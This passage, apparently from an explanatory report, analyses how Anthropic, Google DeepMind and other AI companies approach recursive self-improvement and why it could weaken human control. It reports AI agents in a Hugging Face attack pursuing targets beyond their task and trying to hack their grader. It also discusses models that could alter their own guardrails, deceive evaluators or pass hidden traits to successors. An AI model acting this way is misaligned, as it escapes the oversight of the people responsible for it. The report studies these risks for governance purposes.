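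The first two answers support only the second future. They are reasons to expect people with better tools to do research faster, but even an endless supply of fast research done without good judgment would still need someone to direct it. Only the last answer leads to full RSI, and Favaro and Clark called it the less conservative reading of their evidence.

They also explained why a company in the second future would not speed up without limit. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not been sped up limit the speed of the whole. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if people in a laboratory keep 5% of the work and AI does the other 95% ten times as fast, the laboratory speeds up about sevenfold. Even if AI did its share instantly, the laboratory could never work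 more than twenty times as fast, because the human 5% would still take as long as before.

This makes the second future less stable than it looks in the table. The human share of the work keeps people in charge, but it is also the bottleneck. A company that wanted to go beyond twenty times would have to hand over some of that 5%, and a company whose rivals had already done so would feel pressure to follow. The industry could drift towards full RSI without anyone deciding in favor of it.

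Favaro and Clark wrote that one of the things they were least certain about was whether and how the alignment problem would be solved under full RSI. Models might be aligned and skilled enough to find solutions that people had missed, or wise enough to halt development if they could not find any. Alternatively, inherited flaws might build up until people lost control. They added that people might fail to build the tools needed to determine which of these was happening.

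The hope that models would halt on their own is the weakest part of this account. A model that could recognize an alignment failure, and would stop because of it, would already have much of the alignment that is in doubt. The worry about tools deserves more attention than it got, because if researchers couldn't tell the good path from the bad one, they wouldn't know when to intervene.

The report also tempers expectations of sudden change outside the laboratory. Favaro and Clark wrote that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or hold elections sooner than a constitution allows. They were describing how the future would feel to most people, but a society would also use elections and legislation to respond to a laboratory that had gone wrong. The slowness they found reassuring for daily life is therefore less reassuring for control.

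### A pause that Anthropic did not call for

In the report, Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the *option* to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and they expected Anthropic to use it if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. This was more cautious than Fortune's (2026) description of Anthropic as "urging an industrywide pause in AI development".

Anthropic saw verification as the obstacle to a joint pause, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and a company that secretly carried on while the others stopped could take the lead. Someone would also have to define what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. One laboratory could stop alone immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mostly change who was in front.

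Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the report was "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Hindustan Times understood why readers might be cynical, since any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but thought Anthropic's leaders seemed sincere. Giansiracusa was right that the report didn't commit the company to an immediate slowdown, but it did commit Anthropic's institute to research on how a credible pause could work, a modest promise that outsiders can check.

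Amodei published his own policy proposals the same month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

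He now counted automated AI research among the dangers because it makes other dangers arrive sooner. In the chapter on economics, he also treated it as a source of wealth, writing that AI's ability to build better AI might "supercharge" growth, though he feared the growth would come with extreme inequality. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears only in a footnote that points to Favaro and Clark's report.

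The proposal also had a gap, because it gave the government power over a model's deployment, but a company can use a model internally to build its successor before releasing it to any customer. If the government blocked the release, the company would lose revenue but could keep using the model to build the next one, unless the law also covered internal use. Amodei's later proposals address internal use directly.

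He said that AI might one day need stricter rules, like those for nuclear materials, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". He held this view for about three months.

### A reason to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Self-improvement was the first of his two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that companies should pursue self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

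His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He was struck that the agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

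The two reasons are parts of one argument. The attack had convinced Amodei that capable systems were already misaligned, and he thought that a swarm with the same misalignment and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. Self-improvement supplies those abilities, and if alignment work doesn't speed up as well, the same flaw does more harm in each more capable system. The argument holds even if no model builds its successor alone and no flaw passes from one generation to the next. It applies in the second of Favaro and Clark's futures, where people still set the direction, and so to Anthropic's actual situation.

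Amodei's argument does require capabilities to be growing faster than safety. To show that self-improvement had started at Anthropic, he linked to the June report, but its internal data stop in May, so they can't be evidence of an acceleration that began in the summer. METR's November finding that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled was better support. For the claim that safety was lagging, he relied on the OpenAI incident and on similar but less severe ones elsewhere, including at Anthropic. These incidents prove that alignment is incomplete, but they are weaker evidence of whether the gap between capabilities and safety is widening.

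Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown when campaigners called for a pause in 2023. He thought nobody could have used the time well. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models could teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong. He believed that if slowing down gained even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability, researchers could greatly reduce the risk.

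The value of a delay does depend on what people can do with it, but the reasoning is a little too convenient for a developer, who can always say that the next model will be more informative than this one. It also covers only technical research. The treaties and inspection regimes that Favaro and Clark found missing in June took decades to build in other fields, and governments could have started on them in 2023 without help from the models.

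In January, Amodei said he would support stronger action if he saw stronger evidence of concrete danger. In his September essay, after a summer of incidents and rapid progress, he cited such evidence and asked for stronger action, so it would be unfair to call the essay a reversal.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. His objection is to Anthropic's role and doesn't bear on whether self-improvement is dangerous. It also applies to only part of the plan, since Amodei wanted governments to hold other companies to Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators and expected some forms of coordination to need government support.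 Still, if every company slowed down, Anthropic would keep its lead, whatever Amodei's motives.

### "Dangerous and ill-advised"

By November the criticism had become more pointed. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a statement from 18 November, warned against the "breakneck pursuit" of RSI. Twelve days later Amodei published Part 2 of his essay, in which he proposed five principles for legislation on frontier AI, including a speed limit to prevent full RSI.

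Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei describing self-improvement as a spectrum and complaining that people treat it as something a company either does or doesn't do. At one end, companies have for years used models to make calculations on their chips more efficient or to write code that filters data. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, "all without any human intervention and understanding". Amodei called this "full RSI" and believed it would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do it".

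"Any AI company" includes Anthropic, so Amodei made no exception for a careful developer in the case of full RSI. Yet he usually treats the danger as a matter of choice, and he said in the same essay that the right choices could make the risks very small. His definition of full RSI probably explains the difference, because a company cannot make careful choices about a process that it neither takes part in nor understands.

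Read literally, the definition counts development as full RSI only if both human intervention and human understanding are absent. A company that approved each new model without understanding it would still be intervening, so it could deny that it was doing full RSI. Amodei presumably did not intend that reading, but a law would have to exclude it.

Amodei was also describing a longer process than Clark had in May. Clark's forecast requires only one model that can produce a successor without people, while the far end of Amodei's spectrum is a chain of such successors. A company could therefore reach Clark's milestone in 2028 without doing what Amodei condemned, for example if its staff then spent a year studying the new model.

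Amodei said that regulators needed "a principled way to draw a line" between the two ends of the spectrum. He suggested a waiting period before a new model may help improve later ones, which would, in words quoted by The Straits Times, "prevent it from accelerating out of control". A waiting period limits how fast one generation can follow another. It does not by itself require anyone to understand the next generation or help build it, so it is better suited to slowing full RSI than to preventing it.

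### Slower, but not stopped

Amodei's opposition to a halt did not change. In September he wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training or technical progress. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits were great and that safe AI was possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, which leaves that judgment to Anthropic.

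This is hard to reconcile with the June report, in which Favaro and Clark thought it would be good for the world to be able to pause and expected Anthropic to join a pause it could verify. Some of the conflict is only apparent, since a pause is infeasible today partly because nobody can verify one, and a verified pause that included China would answer the worry about authoritarian states. But Amodei also called a pause undesirable, and he did not exempt a temporary one. Clark's text gives more reason than Amodei's to hope that Anthropic would stop if everyone else did.

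Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, the "Race to the Top", is to adopt safe practices that rivals then copy in order to compete for staff and customers. He admitted that this works best for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took this as an admission that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence, and objected that doing so draws others into that race as well as the race for safety. Amodei did not concede that much, and he denied that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But Mowshowitz is right about the effect on rivals. When Anthropic uses Claude to build a better Claude and pulls ahead, its competitors have a reason to do the same with their own models.

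Mowshowitz also objected that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that careful work can make the risks small. After the September essay, Häggström had compared Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow to 50. After reading Part 2, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50, and that in either case the driver needed to stop the car. He considered it obvious that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, without waiting for others to do the same.

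The comparison assumes that braking removes the danger, but in Amodei's picture the other cars on the road, some with worse drivers, will keep going. Favaro and Clark had made the same point about a pause by one laboratory. Yet Amodei's remark about acceleration weakens his argument. If a leading company speeds up the whole field by being ahead, the field should slow down at least somewhat when that company stops. How much time this would gain depends on how closely Anthropic's rivals are following it and whether they also want AI to build its successor.

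## Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI on self-improving AI

How much time a halt at Anthropic could gain would depend partly on the plans of rivals such as Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis cofounded the lab and ran it until August 2026. He has been open about its interest in self-improvement. At Davos in January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he referred to "this self-improvement loop that we're all working on". But he was less sure than Amodei, who sat beside him, that the loop could run without people.

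### Can the loop close without people?

Hassabis's first doubt was about checking results. Coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can quickly test whether code runs or a proof holds. Testing a new chemical compound or a prediction in physics may need an experiment, which takes longer. He also thought that AI might lack the more basic ability to come up with the question or the hypothesis in the first place, which he considered "much much harder" than working on existing problems.

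Hassabis had made a similar point a year earlier in an interview with *Time* (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). He defines AGI as AI with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, and his test for it is whether the system could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the 1900s.

These doubts apply less to AI research than to chemistry, because most AI experiments run on computers and many produce a score that a program can read. Hassabis partly accepted this at Davos, saying he could "definitely see" self-improvement working in coding and mathematics. His point about asking the right question is harder to dismiss, because Favaro and Clark also found that Claude was weak at judging which problems matter.

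Hassabis called it "an unknown" whether the self-improvement loop could fully close, and said that some domains might need AGI first. Amodei expected self-improvement to come first and bring very powerful AI sooner. If Hassabis is right, self-improvement is a weaker reason to expect AGI soon. The delay would give people time to prepare, but it wouldn't make the loop itself any safer, because the loop would start with a much more capable system.

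Hassabis also expected hardware to slow progress. He counts robotics as part of AGI, and robots have to be built and tested in the physical world. In the same week, Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reported his view that shortages of parts such as high-bandwidth memory were limiting how fast the industry could grow. Albergotti suggested that these limits might act as natural guardrails, though temporary ones, since manufacturers are trying to end the shortages.

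By May, Hassabis was saying of self-improvement that "all the leading labs are quite focused on that" in Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, and he expected clear gains in the speed of research. So far he saw "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive. This is a restrained claim about acceleration. In the terms used earlier, soft self-improvement is AI assistance with some automation, and it is little evidence of whether an AI system could take over choosing the direction of research.

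### The danger Hassabis names

In both the Davos discussion and the May interview, Hassabis said that self-improving systems carry risks, but he didn't say what they were. At Davos he added that "we should discuss" them. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, later asked about deceptive models and a malign AI, Hassabis talked about people who might misuse the technology. He also said it would be much harder to make sure systems were safe if separate projects raced each other. He was confident that researchers could solve the technical problem if they had enough time and worked together.

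That warning about racing would apply to powerful AI however people built it. Hassabis was more specific in his 2025 interview with Perrigo, where he separated misuse from what he called "AGI risk itself", the risk from systems that act more and more on their own. He asked how people could stay in charge of such systems, understand them and build guardrails that even a very capable, self-improving system could not move. He called this an extremely difficult challenge.

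Hassabis's worry about movable guardrails concerns human control. An ordinary model works within limits its developers have set, but a model that helps build the next one might be able to change those limits, for instance by editing the software that restricts it or by choosing training data that weakens a rule in its successor. Hassabis didn't describe these routes himself, so they are only one way to understand his worry.

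In the same interview, he also refused to say how likely the danger was, because he thought nobody knew enough to put a number on it. He noted that eminent researchers disagreed about whether AI would try to escape human control. He thought keeping control might be much easier than people expected, but he still considered the risk significant and wanted researchers to measure it beforehand.

Hassabis made his next clear statement in July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, where he wrote that people would need robust safeguards "to maintain control of increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems". He placed this need "on the horizon", after the cyber risks that had already appeared and the nuclear and biological ones that might soon follow. The essay has only one sentence on the subject, but it clearly identifies the danger as loss of control.

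Mowshowitz, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, complained that Hassabis wouldn't name the downside risks. He quoted Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Soares objected that Hassabis wrote "even the experts disagree" without saying that they disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5% or at least 50%. The complaint is fair about the stakes, because a reader who didn't know the field could think Hassabis was worried mainly about hackers and jobs. It is less fair about self-improvement, because Hassabis did name that problem and left out only its consequences.

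Hassabis returned to the subject in August, when ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) presented a 15-minute video in which he explained why he worries about AI going rogue and described how AI had handled chess. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. Chess made this easy in one respect, because the rules determine the result of every game. Developers have no such rule for judging whether a new AI model has good values, so a system could keep improving at everything they can score while getting worse in ways they can't.

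### A watchdog and a slower pace

Hassabis has said for some time that he would prefer slower progress. At Davos he said a slightly slower pace might help society "get this right", though it would take coordination. When Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope his work took longer, he agreed this "would be better for the world". She replied that he and Amodei could do something about it.

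In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the United States.

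Several of the proposed tests matter for control. Evaluators would look for deception and attempts to get around safety measures, and check that a model's reasoning appears in text people can read. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. It would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Hassabis wrote that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the situation became serious enough.

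He wanted the body to be operating before the end of 2026 and told Axios that the other major lab leaders agreed with the general idea. Axios reported that he had spent months explaining the plan to those leaders, the Trump administration and European officials.

For self-improvement, the main weakness is that the tests happen before a *release*. Mowshowitz quoted Eli Tyre, who asked whether a company would be exempt if it never released its best model and used it only internally to develop more powerful AI. Aaron Scher, another critic in the discussion, similarly argued that much of the risk lies in internal use. Amodei's June proposal had the same gap, which suggests that both men were still thinking of AI mainly as a product that companies sell.

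Soares also thought Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model turned out to be dangerous. But the essay proposed that a model that failed a mandatory test could not enter the American market, and that the body could coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis didn't explain who would order the slowdown or check that companies complied. Scher doubted that the proposed body could do either.

When Amodei called for pacing in September, Outlook India reported that Google DeepMind was not endorsing an industry slowdown. The lab was continuing to research self-improvement while investing in safeguards, including a published plan for controlling AI agents and a "double-blind" scheme in which evaluators test systems without knowing which company made them.

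This was the company's position and not necessarily that of Hassabis, who had handed over the laboratory to Koray Kavukcuoglu in August and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. The two positions also conflict less than they seem to. Hassabis had always said that slowing down would need coordination, and Google could agree and still decline to go first. But somebody has to start the coordination, and an offer from a company of Google's size would have been useful in September.

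Hassabis continued to call for the watchdog. In Dublin on 14 October, he called recent hacking by AI agents "early warning shots", according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026). He said the incidents had been minor because the systems were not yet very powerful, but could become major within a couple of years unless companies and governments did more about security.

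In the same speech he asked developers to use new models to find and fix weaknesses in software before releasing the models. Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* quotes him as wanting to "asymmetrically power the defenders". The safety benefit he described is what a finished model can do for cybersecurity. Unlike OpenAI's leaders, he didn't say that AI systems that do AI research would solve alignment.

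As at Davos, he said that ideas in the natural sciences still need testing in the real world, though he now said AI might help come up with the hypothesis. Sina's *谷歌AI一号人物哈萨比斯最新访谈，RSI很可怕，AI主要作用应该是推进科学和医学* (2026), a Chinese summary of his November conversation with the investor Reid Hoffman, calls RSI "frightening" in its headline. That is stronger than anything in his January or May remarks, but headlines often use strong words, so it is weak evidence that his view has changed.

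### AlphaEvolve

Google has published measurements of one small case of AI improving AI. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a coding agent that searches for better algorithms. Gemini, Google's family of AI models, proposes changes to a program. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. People choose the problem and write the evaluator.

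Google used AlphaEvolve to improve its data center scheduling, hardware design and AI model training, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. Its best-known result was making a kernel, a small program that carries out a heavy calculation on a chip, run 23% faster. The kernel multiplies matrices during Gemini's training, and the speedup cut Gemini's training time by about 1%.

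Amdahl's law explains the gap between the two figures. A kernel that runs 23% faster needs about 19% less time (1 − 1/1.23). If that cuts total training time by only 1%, the kernel must have originally taken up about 5% of it. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive cuts of 1% (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5), and engineers would probably find the easiest ones first.

Still, Gemini helped make Gemini's training cheaper, which is RSI in the broad sense. Google presented the result as an engineering gain, and so as an acceleration claim, and gave a modest figure. A cheaper training run doesn't make the next model smarter unless the company spends the savings on something that does. AlphaEvolve is therefore closer to Chalmers's speed explosion than to Good's intelligence explosion, though it is far from both.

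AlphaEvolve also fits Hassabis's view that the loop needs a problem with a score a computer can calculate. The speed of a kernel is an ideal example. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since tried to reduce the resources needed to get such scores. Playtech describes Dream-RSI, a framework in which AI agents use records of their earlier searches to build a simulator, where they can try out thousands of search strategies without repeating every resource-intensive experiment. Any such simulator may be wrong in places the agents haven't explored, so a strategy that does well in it could fail in practice.

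### From early signs to the "RSI treadmill"

Google's public statements became bolder in the autumn. On *The Pomp Podcast* on 16 September, Logan Kilpatrick, a member of Google DeepMind's technical staff, said that the company was beginning to see a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. According to Playtech, he didn't mean a model rewriting its own code or parameters. He suggested that other leading laboratories were seeing the same thing, and pointed to recent versions of Gemini released only weeks apart.

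Frequent releases are poor evidence of a feedback loop. A company can release models more often because it has bought more chips, hired more people or decided to ship smaller improvements. Kilpatrick presented Gemini 4 as the next test, hoping it would show the gains from using AI in research. But he also described it as Google's largest and most ambitious pretraining run so far. A larger run should produce a better model anyway, so it would be hard to tell how much of any improvement came from using AI in research.

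Google's cofounder Sergey Brin went further in October, at a round table on Gemini 4 Argon, the first of the new models. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, quotes him as saying that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Google's researchers and models were working together on the models' next versions. On 28 October Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases, and that he expected RSI to speed them up further over the next twelve months.

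Brin and Pichai claimed that AI research was accelerating, but in the same week as Brin's remarks, Google DeepMind published a safety report on Argon that found no significant end-to-end acceleration. iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) points out the mismatch. After asking twelve senior leaders and specialists for their views, Google DeepMind rated the risk from AI-accelerated AI research as low for now. It attributed Argon's better-than-expected performance to more investment and computing power.

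The statements are compatible. Brin said models were helping to build their successors, which can be true even if people remain the bottleneck and the whole process runs no faster. Pichai was describing training and releases, which are only parts of research. But the tone of each statement suited its audience. Investors heard that RSI would make Google faster, while readers of a safety report learned that it had hardly begun to do so.

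Some Google staff seemed to side with Brin. Vihan Jain, who leads work on RSI at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that the model was built into its own evolution, according to iXBT. He saw a sign of progress in his colleagues' requests, writing that RSI speeds up when the people who refine a model after pretraining want more access to Argon instead of more chips. This is only an anecdote, but a company could measure the same shift by tracking how its researchers choose to spend their budgets.

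Kavukcuoglu made the boldest claim in late November, when he told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. He was the first head of Google DeepMind to credit recursive self-improvement with a specific run of models. In the same interview, he said that Google would keep human oversight of the process because of concerns about losing control as AI became more capable.

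*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the *Financial Times* did not directly quote Kavukcuoglu using the words "recursive self-improvement" and gave no figure for how much the technique had helped. According to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), he attributed only part of the recent progress to it. On a DeepMind podcast earlier that month, Kavukcuoglu had said that agents controlled only a portion of the computing power used to train the next Gemini, and that people still decided the direction.

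Google judged in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its research. If self-improvement drove the jump in capabilities, that judgement was either wrong or out of date within weeks. If the judgement still held, Kavukcuoglu overstated RSI's role. Google could settle the matter by repeating its assessment for the later Gemini 4 models and publishing the result.

Kavukcuoglu's promise on oversight is also easy to keep. According to Faisal, he promised never to give up human oversight *completely*, which, like OpenAI's "human supervision", could mean very little oversight. The promise does rule out full RSI as a goal, and it shows that he shares Hassabis's worry about control.

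Google DeepMind's researchers have been more cautious than its leaders in predicting where self-improving AI will lead. Mentat, a site that summarizes research, describes a 57-page paper by fourteen of them, including DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg. They treat RSI as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are larger models, a new kind of algorithm, and large groups of AI agents that achieve together what none could alone. They expect limits on data, energy and hardware to matter, though they write that runaway acceleration "cannot be ruled out".

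Genewein (2026) sets out the same four routes in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute. He thinks the period after AGI is shifting from a subject of philosophical speculation to one of experiments and governance. On this view, a rule that stopped self-improvement would not stop progress towards superintelligence, because three other routes would remain open. Such a rule might still close the route on which people are most likely to lose track of what they are building.

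### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reported early self-improvement more than a year before Kilpatrick did. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. He gave no figure or example to support this acceleration claim, so it is impossible to tell whether he meant more than the coding help that Hassabis later called soft self-improvement.

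Zuckerberg also wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it released as open source. He didn't connect these concerns to self-improvement. But once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with enough chips can use the model to help build a successor, and the company can't impose human oversight on that work or take the model back.

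Mustafa Suleyman joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI division. In a 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review, he had singled out recursive self-improvement as a capability that needs limits. He argued that nobody should let an AI system update its own code without oversight, and that governments might even require a licence for it, as they do for handling anthrax or nuclear materials.

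A licence would apply to the activity itself, even if the company didn't plan to release the result, so it would avoid the gap in Hassabis's plan. The difficulty is defining which activities need a licence. AlphaEvolve rewrote code that trains Gemini, with people choosing the task and the test, and few people would want to restrict that as tightly as anthrax. In his 2025 essay on "humanist superintelligence", Suleyman took a similarly cautious approach to Microsoft's own plans. He wanted systems that work on particular problems within limits, and rejected unbounded systems with a high degree of autonomy.

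At the same Dublin summit as Hassabis, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that rogue AI behavior had made 2026 a "sobering year" and that safety urgently needed new rules to catch up with innovation, The Indian Express reported. He criticized the "allergy" to regulation in parts of the industry. Smith was responding to the behavior of existing agents, so his remarks support outside control of AI in general and not a limit on self-improvement in particular.

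Elon Musk's reply, "Dario is right," is hard to classify because he didn't say which parts of Amodei's September essay he was endorsing. The essay contained an acceleration claim, a control claim and a plan. Outlook India read the reply as support for Amodei's argument but not for any specific policy, and noted that Musk's company xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development.

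Musk has supported slowing AI development more consistently than he has slowed his own. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He announced xAI that July, before the six months had passed.

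## How self-improvement could weaken human control, according to the executives

Musk didn't say what he thought Amodei was right about, and other executives also tend to warn about losing control without explaining how it would happen. When they do explain, they make four arguments. AI systems could improve faster than people can test and understand them (speed). Flaws in one model could pass to the models it builds (inheritance). Developers could lose the ability to see how their models reason (visibility). And people could stop making the important decisions while remaining nominally in charge (displacement).

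None of the executives lays these out as premises and conclusions, so a reader has to fill in some of the steps.

### Speed

Amodei's main worry in September was that self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. The argument depends on three premises: AI-driven research makes each new model arrive sooner, testing and understanding a model don't speed up as much, and companies keep building as fast as they can. If all three are true, developers will know less about each successive model by the time they use it to build the next one. Eventually they would rely on a system with a dangerous ability or tendency that nobody has had time to find.

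Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that how fast progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. His post appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

A hypothetical example shows how development could outpace safety testing. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build the first generation of a model, each later generation takes half as long as the one before, and safety testing always takes 30 days. The company starts building each new generation as soon as it finishes the last, without waiting for the tests to finish.

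| Generation | Days to build | Finished on day | Tests end on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 180 | 210 |
| 2 | 90 | 270 | 300 |
| 3 | 45 | 315 | 345 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 337.5 | 367.5 |

From the fourth generation on, testing a model takes longer than building it. The company finishes the fourth model about a week before the tests on the third are complete. If those tests revealed a serious flaw in the third model, the company would already have used it to build the fourth.

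The halving is a simplifying assumption, and it can't hold for long. If it continued forever, the company would finish infinitely many models by day 360. If each generation instead took 10% less time to build than the last, build time would first fall below 30 days with the nineteenth generation, which the company would start after more than four years. That would leave much more time to improve the tests.

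Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. On METR's website in July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper that models whether feedback from AI research could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict many years of progress could fit into months.

Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research told Transformer that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be driving the biggest innovations in AI today, whereas a company with AI systems of the same quality could run thousands or millions of copies. He estimates that capabilities could rise a thousandfold in a year. Research based on interviews with AI researchers suggests a smaller change, with progress speeding up two to twenty times. Davidson's comparison probably overstates the effect of adding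 researchers, since a million copies would still have to share the same chips to run their experiments. But even if progress only doubled in speed, people would have half as long to prepare for each advance.

Goldstein goes much further than the executives do. He writes that because AI can continuously modify its own code, self-improvement will compress the timeline for innovation from months to "literally seconds". Editing code may take seconds, but training a large model with the edited code takes far longer. The speed argument doesn't depend on innovation happening that fast.

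A better objection is that the company in the example could finish testing each model before using it to build the next. Each generation would then take at least 30 days, however good the company's AI became. Faster development weakens human control only if people let it get ahead of testing. Amodei would probably agree, because he thinks the risk depends on developers' choices.

Waiting is hard, partly because rivals may not wait and partly because a model can pass a test without researchers understanding it. A month of testing can reveal problems that testers know how to look for, but not those they haven't imagined. Amodei wrote in September that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de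 la IA* reports that he would use an extra year or two to improve alignment techniques, safety evaluations, internal procedures and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

Anthropic has since tried a shorter delay. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei said helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reported. Extra time evidently helps with security work, but it may not be enough for understanding a model, which could require ideas that six more weeks wouldn't produce.

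Governments need time too. In his June essay on policy, Amodei compared the political system to Treebeard, the wise tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, in The Decoder, explains that unregulated AI is an approaching army in this comparison. A company can hire more testers or buy them more chips, but it can't do much to shorten a public debate. This makes the second premise more plausible for society as a whole than for a single laboratory.

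### Inheritance

In a post quoted by Axios, Clark raised the possibility that each version of Claude could build the next without human involvement. Anthropic fears that the rare flaws in today's models would then compound as each version passed them on to the next.

A flaw can pass from one model to the next without compounding. It compounds only if the process as a whole magnifies it rather than correcting it. Suppose, as another invented example, that a model misbehaves in one out of every 10,000 tasks. After ten generations, the rate would be about one in ten if it doubled with each generation, but about one in ten million if it halved each time.

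A model wouldn't need to intend any of this. Pachocki describes one possible route, through a training method developers already use. During reinforcement learning, AI systems usually judge whether a model's actions fit the company's written principles, and the training process rewards the model accordingly. An AI judge with a blind spot could fail to penalize behavior that violates those principles, and the new model could learn that behavior.

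Flawed training environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks, could also weaken human control. Infobae reported that Amodei attributed Anthropic's own security incidents partly to imperfect filtering of broken environments. He didn't blame an AI system for the filtering, but if AI took over that job, a mistake in one generation's filter could affect every model that later trained on the environments it let through.

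Research on "subliminal learning" provides some experimental support for inheritance. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model, the teacher, to display a trait such as an obsession with cats while it produced something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. They then trained another model, the student, on the numbers. The data didn't mention cats, but the student sometimes picked up the obsession and answered a question about its favorite animal with cat puns.

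Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model whose weights are public. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found it in one of Google's small open models. If a developer uses one model to write training data for another, reading the data and removing everything objectionable may not be enough.

The experiments differ greatly from Anthropic's scenario. The students were existing models given some additional training, whereas a new frontier model usually goes through pretraining and many later stages, any of which might weaken an inherited trait. The researchers also chose the trait and looked for it afterwards. Passing a trait to one student doesn't show that it would get stronger over ten generations.

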